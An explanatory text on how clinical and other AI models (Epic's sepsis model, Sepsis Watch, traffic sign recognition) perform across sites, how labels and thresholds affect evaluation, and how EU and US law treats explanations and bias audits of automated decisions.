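Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis detector that engineers trained at another hospital. Sepsis may be more common among its patients. If patients with and without sepsis otherwise look the same as before, the detector still ranks them equally well and its AUROC stays the same, but its probabilities are too low. Engineers can correct them with

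p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π and π′ are the shares of patients with sepsis at the old and new hospitals. If the share rises from 5% to 10%, a predicted probability of 20% should become 35%. The only new number is π′, which the hospital can estimate to within about two percentage points by labelling 1,000 randomly chosen patients.

The inputs may change too. Some laboratories report lactate, which often rises in sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, so the number is about nine times as large. An engineer who notices this can convert the units without any labels. Differences between hospitals' patients are harder to handle. Where most intensive care patients receive drugs that raise blood pressure, a normal reading is less reassuring, and engineers need local labels to retrain the detector. If the hospital doesn't record a measurement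 that the detector depends on, more labels may not make up for its absence.

Hospitals with similar patients can still record data differently. If doctors at the first hospital ordered a lactate test only when they suspected sepsis, the detector may treat any lactate result, even a normal one, as a warning sign. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the detector would then raise many false alarms. Retraining on local labels can fix this if the labels are sound, but labels based on sepsis codes may not be.

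### Recognizing sepsis and predicting it

Most deployed sepsis tools try to predict sepsis instead of recognizing it, because a warning is most useful before doctors have noticed anything. A recognition label records whether the patient has sepsis now. A prediction label records whether sepsis will begin within the next h hours. If it begins at hour T, the label at hour t is

y_t = 1 if t < T ≤ t + h, and 0 otherwise.

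If sepsis begins at hour 20 and h is 6, hours 14 to 19 are positive. An alarm at hour 10 counts as false, even though the patient later develops sepsis.

A predictor can therefore score badly even if it identifies the patient's current condition correctly, because the illness may not yet show in the data. It can also score well by using the tests and drugs that doctors may order when they suspect the illness before its recorded onset. So a lower score at a new hospital does not prove that the mapping from data to concept no longer holds.

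### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model computes a score from a weighted sum of a patient's data, much like the hypertension model described earlier. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the labels came from billing codes for sepsis, and onset was defined as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

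Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). They labelled patients as having sepsis if they met the CDC's criteria, or if they had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ failure. They excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

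Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. At the threshold the researchers used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so it would rarely have alerted doctors to sepsis they were slow to treat.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases and could not have changed the AUROC.

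The researchers changed the label and which scores counted, as well as testing the model in a new hospital, so the drop in AUROC does not isolate the effect of the move. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so if alerts around the time of treatment counted as correct, the model could score well by following the doctor's diagnosis. It loses that advantage when researchers remove the later scores.

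Later tests found large differences between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs across external studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance accounts for almost none of the variation between hospitals.

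### The locally adapted version

Epic released a second version in 2022 and told TechTarget that it was designed to handle such differences between sites (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The new version uses a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

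*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background, so the study could compare them on the same patients and Sepsis-3 labels. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

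| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds are a good reason to test locally. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

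The last row of the table covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. If they count as missed, Michigan's recall falls from 60% to about 42%.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't separate the effect of local data from that of the better design and labels. Even with local data, the model did worse at some sites than others, and worst at the two systems that each consisted only of a large specialist hospital, where more patients developed sepsis after admission.

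Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham. The new version's AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis. Over whole encounters, it was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.85 for the CDC's criteria and 0.94 for a version of the Medicare and Medicaid measure.

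When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, the model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early may therefore have come from doctors who already suspected it. However, counting only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC.

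### One model in Berlin and another in Ohio

Two studies of other sepsis models seem to disagree on whether a model can move to a new site without retraining. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a neural network on a public database of US intensive care stays and ran it unchanged on records from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, at the emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio.

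| | Berlin | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,132 intensive care stays | 205,005 emergency department visits |
| Share with sepsis | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Sepsis label | Different from the one used in training | Same as at Duke |
| AUROC | 0.67, compared with 0.84 on US test data | 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites |

The drop would have meant many more false alarms in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of positive cases, the network would have raised an alarm in 55% of the hours it monitored patients without sepsis, compared with 25% in the US data. Sepsis was almost twice as common in Berlin as in the US data, but that alone would not lower the AUROC.

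The sepsis label changed because the Berlin records had no microbiology data, so the researchers could not check whether doctors had ordered cultures. Instead, they treated an infection as suspected if a patient received antibiotics for at least three days. In the US data, only 74% of the patients with sepsis had been on antibiotics that long, so about a quarter of the US cases would apparently not have counted as sepsis under the Berlin rule.

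The patients and their treatment also differed. In Berlin, 83% of patients with sepsis received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 33% in the US data. The network's inputs also recorded which measurements were missing, and this can reflect a hospital's testing habits.

Part of the gap came from the scoring method. The US test included many easy hours shortly before discharge, when patients without sepsis were clearly getting better. When Do and colleagues cut off these patients' records at times matched to the onset of sepsis in other patients, the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that AUROC fell by 0.07 and 0.09 in two other European databases and by 0.10 in another American one, so it can fall even within the same country.

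Do and colleagues suggest adjusting or retraining the network on local data, but they did not test either remedy. A useful first step would be to relabel the US patients with Berlin's three-day rule and retest the network on them. If the AUROC stayed near 0.84, the label would probably not be the main cause of the drop.

The Ohio test changed less. Both hospitals defined sepsis as at least two signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and a sign of organ damage. The patients were in emergency departments, where Epic's model also did best. The model's inputs include many of the measurements that define this label, such as heart rate and white blood cell count, which may make the label easier to predict. Epic's model scored highest on the Medicare and Medicaid measure, which also uses signs of inflammation, even though Epic had trained it on Sepsis-3.

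The Ohio result is therefore good evidence that a model can work in another emergency department that uses the same label, but weak evidence that it would work in intensive care. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* also reports modest precision, 16% to 24% at 60% recall. The lowest figure came from the site with the highest AUROC, probably because sepsis was rarer there.

### When the alerts change the data

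A deployed model can also change the records that researchers later use to test it. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason unrelated to infection, and after an alert, a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The patient may now meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, in which case the alert counts as correct. Conversely, an alert counts as a false alarm if it leads to prompt treatment that prevents organ failure. Retraining the model on these records would mean using labels that its own alerts helped create.

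Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated their results. But the share of patients with sepsis didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. They saw no decline over five and a half months, which is too short to rule out slower changes. The Sepsis Watch results are more encouraging, since its training data ended in 2015 and the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid pandemic.

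### How many local labels a hospital needs

The number of local encounters a hospital needs depends on whether it wants to retrain a model, set its alert threshold or check its labels. Mass General Brigham trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Software computed the sepsis labels, so nobody had to review the charts by hand. Fewer encounters may be enough to adjust an existing model. Valan and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a small amount of local data improved sepsis predictions at new sites, though the predictions remained worse than at the original sites. None of these studies establishes a minimum.

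Setting a threshold takes much less data. Estimating a recall of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 369 sepsis cases, by the formula used earlier. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, this requires about 9,000 encounters, or slightly more than a month of patients. A small hospital might need a year or more to collect that many.

The labels also need checking against charts. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their software applied the definitions correctly. This can catch a badly written query. But if the 35 came from all the patients, only about one would have had sepsis, so the review could show very little about how many cases the labels missed. A hospital could learn more from the same number of charts by choosing some labelled patients and some unlabelled patients who had received antibiotics or had failing organs.

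### Reading speed limits on real roads

In 2026, Thatcham Research drove three production cars, including the MG ZS mentioned earlier, about 4,500 miles on British roads to test how well they read road signs. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct where the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
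| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

These figures are for the whole system, including maps, so they don't measure sign recognition alone. The Tesla had trouble with electronic LED signs and with rural roads where its map data was poorer. More labelled photographs might help with the LED signs, but errors in the map have to be corrected in the map itself. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW was often out by much more.

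All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, such as 15 or 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, recommends filtering out readings that are not valid limits in the country where the car is being driven. The filter needs a list of legal limits but no new labels. It would stop a car from braking for an impossible limit, but the car would still have to identify the correct one.

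There is less evidence from the road about foreign signs. The Polish signs that Zhao and colleagues' models recognized without training images from the region were already cropped from photographs. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, is introducing drives of around 1,200 miles across at least three European countries. Those drives should be a better test.

Thatcham's published figures also don't separate worn or hidden signs from clean ones, and the official European test normally leaves out stretches with partly hidden signs. A car has some protection because it sees each sign several times as it approaches. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. One detection can therefore be enough, though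 a false reading can also persist. If a car misses a faded sign in 70% of looks and gets five independent looks, it misses the sign completely only 17% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the sign is equally faded in every look, so the looks are not independent.

This memory may help explain why deliberately altered signs have less effect on production cars than on research models. Wang and colleagues tried published methods of hiding signs from cameras on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect and the other two worked reliably. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Tests on research models therefore seem to overstate the danger for most cars, but a few cars may still have serious weaknesses.

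Road authorities can also make the task easier. After 100 days of trials with a self-driving car on public roads, the University of Queensland (2026) recommended making signs more consistent and repeating speed limits more often, so that a car that misreads one sign has another chance to read the limit. The cars could also report damaged signs to the authorities.

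## Whether a concept first asked for after a decision can be supplied

A hospital that tests a sepsis detector knows beforehand which concept it is looking for, but a court often doesn't. A lawsuit can depend on a concept that nobody mentioned until months after the decision, and the system may have no output for it.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought it mattered a great deal whether the terms people may ask about are known in advance. If a law makes them clear, engineers can collect examples and train a system to map its inputs to those terms. The group expected few difficulties there, since companies already have procedures for adapting to new standards. In litigation, however, the parties generally settle the list of relevant terms only after the event. A patient's lawyer can ask a doctor a new question about an old diagnosis, but engineers cannot get a new term out of an AI system without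 additional training data. In the group's example, if nobody has recorded people's ages, nobody can work out which other variables in the data are proxies for age.

The doctor also has disadvantages in this comparison. The same group points out that people are often wrong about why they made a decision, and that social pressure can affect their answers. Nobody can return a doctor to the same state of mind and change one fact about the patient, but engineers can do something close to this with a program if they have kept the program and its input.

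### Stored inputs and agreed stand-ins

AI systems do not automatically record their decisions, and deleting the data saves space and protects privacy, so someone has to decide what to store when designing the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended storing enough data from each decision to reconstruct and probe it later. For a network that reads X-rays, this means keeping the image and the exact version of the network, because running the old X-ray through a retrained network tests a different program. Storing only the predicted concepts is not enough, because scores for ten findings may not answer a later question about an eleventh.

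Once they have the inputs, engineers may be able to train a stand-in for the new term quickly, especially if they designed the system to be updated. Or the two sides can agree on one, perhaps with a third party's help. In a dispute over age discrimination in hiring, for example, they might use the year each applicant left school. This would give the wrong age for people who finished late, but both sides would know that when they agreed to it.

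If no stand-in is acceptable, the parties can agree to judge the system by its outcomes. Courts can also draw an inference against the party that could have provided the missing information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. These rules determine which party bears the consequences of the missing record, but they do not show why the system made its decision.

### A question about an old fracture

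Suppose a hospital uses a network to grade knee arthritis from X-rays and gives the worst knees priority for surgery. The network grades one patient's knee as a 1, so the patient faces a long wait. A surgeon later grades the same X-ray as a 3. The patient's lawyer asks whether a healed fracture near the joint lowered the network's grade. Nobody had listed "healed fracture" as a concept, but the hospital kept the X-ray and the network.

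The quickest approach is to ask a pretrained vision-language model whether the X-ray shows a healed fracture. This takes minutes and needs no new training labels, but such models have been less reliable on specialist concepts than on everyday ones, so radiologists would need to check the model's answers on other X-rays. The hospital could also have radiologists label 400 archived X-rays, then fit a linear probe to the network's own embeddings. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on X-rays it wasn't trained on.

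The 2017 argument therefore needs qualifying. Supplying a new concept still takes paired data, but the captions used in pretraining may already provide it, or a few hundred new labels may be enough. Some labels are still needed to check the model's output. For example, a pretrained model can estimate people's ages from photographs, but without some real ages nobody would know how far off the estimates were.

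Even a very good detector would not settle the lawyer's question, because it would not establish that the fracture affected the grade. If the vision-language model is right, we know only that the fracture is visible in the X-ray. The probe's score is evidence only that information about fractures reached the network's embedding.

To see why, suppose the embedding has two entries: z₁ measures how narrow the joint space is, and z₂ is 1 if there is a healed fracture and 0 if not. Here are two networks that share this embedding but compute the grade differently:

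- Network A: ŷ = 0.5 + 2z₁
- Network B: ŷ = 0.5 + 2z₁ − 1.5z₂

The patient's X-ray has z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 1. Network A gives a grade of 2.9 and network B gives 1.4. A probe for fractures would do equally well on both, because it reads the same z₂. But the fracture lowers network B's grade by 1.5 and has no effect on network A's.

Testing whether a network used the fracture means changing only the fracture and running the stored network again, as in the earlier test of how income affects a loan. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that a company can allow such a test without revealing how its software works. With an X-ray, an image editor would have to replace the fracture with normal bone. Network B's grade would then rise from 1.4 to 2.9, and network A's would stay the same.

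The edited X-ray needs the same checks as the altered images discussed earlier. Instead of editing the image, engineers could move the embedding along a concept vector for fractures. But if patients with fractures in the labelled sample also tended to have narrower joints, the vector would partly represent narrowing, and a change in the grade would be hard to interpret.

A probe's failure to find the fracture is weak evidence that the X-ray contained no trace of it, as with the search for patients' sex in the kidney injury network. If there was no trace and the network received no other data about the patient, the fracture could not have affected the grade.

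In a dispute, each side also has a reason to keep trying new phrases or examples until the result suits them. The parties should therefore agree on the definition of a healed fracture, the labelled X-rays and the test before anyone runs the test on the disputed image. The third party proposed in 2017 may now be more useful for supervising this process than for finding a stand-in.

### Why auditors need sensitive labels

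Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an AI system can use a trait it was not given, such as race, contrary to what people often assume about decision-makers, because shopping habits or use of healthcare can reveal a person's age, gender and socio-economic status. A lender's system may therefore still reconstruct ethnicity after it is removed from the data. To find out whether it has, an auditor needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants.

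Gichoya and colleagues, whose work Gronsbell and colleagues summarize, found that deep learning models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, across several types of imaging and even when the images were cropped or degraded. Clinicians cannot identify race from the same images, so a hospital could not get these labels by paying radiologists to re-examine its archive, as it could for fractures. It would have to ask the patients. If a diagnostic model made more mistakes for one racial group, the radiologists using it could not notice this from the images.

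An auditor might try to infer the missing labels instead, but errors in them can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in one group and 50% in another group of the same size. A program guesses each applicant's group and is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the lender's decisions. Among the people it assigns to the first group, the approval rate is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

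For the second group it is 54%. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, but the real gap is 20. If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

### The harm of recording and inferring

Recording sensitive characteristics creates a risk that someone will misuse the data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted regulation to limit its use to checking the system. Otherwise, a lender might prove that its software ignores race, and an employee might then look up the applicant's race and combine it with the software's recommendation.

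Hospitals often lack this information. Gronsbell and colleagues report that in one Boston health system with 1.5 million adult patients, every record included legal sex, but only 20% included gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In a set of nearly 400,000 primary care records from Ontario, 0.8% included gender identity. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information with the gender identity phenotypes described earlier.

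These inferences can be badly wrong. One of the algorithms flagged patients whose recorded sex and gender did not match. When reviewers read the charts of patients flagged for this reason alone, they found that none was transgender. Another algorithm, for patients at HIV clinics in New York, was significantly less accurate for Hispanic people. Algorithms that assign one fixed label also cannot represent a change over time, which matters in a dispute about an old decision.

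A correct inference may do more harm than a wrong one. In a 2022 US survey, 24% of transgender respondents had not told their healthcare providers about their gender, and an algorithm could expose what they had chosen to keep private. Gronsbell and colleagues warn that it could be used for surveillance at a time when some US authorities are criminalizing gender-affirming care and trying to get transgender patients' records. Removing names offers limited protection because people in a small group can be easier to re-identify.

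The review concludes that researchers should stop trying to reconstruct gender from records and develop better ways for people to describe it themselves. That does not conflict with the case for measuring sensitive characteristics in an audit, since both favour asking people over guessing. An audit also doesn't need everyone's answer. To estimate the lender's 20-point gap to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about

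1.96² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 707

applicants from each group. A voluntary survey kept apart from the lending files could provide them. However, people who fear discrimination may be less likely to answer, so the result could still be misleading.

### European law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organization that used the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

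The article lists no terms, so an organization cannot be sure in advance which concepts an explanation will need. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, an explanation that omits the disputed concept might not be enough. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, so if the knee system counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device under Annex I, the patient would have to rely on other laws.

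In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the AI Act's main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their designs later change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

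The Act does not clearly require organizations to store inputs, the most important of the 2017 remedies. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, but the article mentions saving input data only for remote biometric identification searches that produce a match. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A log could therefore record when a system assessed a loan application without preserving the data it used, and the organization might delete the log before a dispute began.

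The July amendments also widened the permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to organizations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. EU data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep the strict necessity requirement, according to the National Law Review. Unlike the postponed rules, this permission already applies, so that developers can prepare.

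Here data protection law does fix the terms in advance, by listing the special categories. Age and sex are not on the list, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them. Article 4a permits the processing of sensitive data but does not itself require anyone to look for bias. It also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could complicate an outside audit, and requires deletion once the organization has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These limits protect the people concerned, but if a court asks two years later whether the system used ethnicity, someone may have to collect the labels again.

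A separate right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies to automated decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU describes its ruling in an Austrian case where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data went into such a decision and how. Handing over an algorithm does not achieve this, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

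This ruling does not list terms either. The explanation has to cover whatever personal data the company used. That works well for income or missed payments, which people already have words for. If the input were a photograph, "we used your photograph" would identify the data but explain very little. The Court required an intelligible explanation, which suggests that a company would have to say more, but the case did not involve images, so the ruling leaves open which concepts the company would have to use.

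### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders to give applicants the specific main reasons for a credit refusal or tell them that they can request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Regulation B includes sample forms with common reasons, such as insufficient income, but a lender may not just tick the closest one if the real reason is missing from the form. A lender whose system works from raw purchase records therefore has to find accurate words for whatever lowered the score, even if nobody had named that pattern before.

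The law specifies in advance which characteristics lenders may not discriminate on, including race, sex and age. But Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring of home loans. Many lenders therefore know which concepts they should test for but lack the labels.

A 2026 change to Regulation B has made that testing harder to replace with statistics on outcomes. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that on 21 July the regulation dropped the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful for its unequal results even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The law firm does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued the rule, says the Act never allowed claims based on effects alone. The National Consumer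 Law Center disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, citing 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, told Bloomberg Government in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* that courts may well reject the change.

While the new rule is in force, a gap in approval rates does not by itself breach Regulation B. An applicant therefore has a greater need for evidence that the system used race, or a proxy for race that it reconstructed from other data, and may also have to prove that the lender intended this. Unless race was recorded for at least some applicants, it would be very hard to show even that the system used race or such a proxy.
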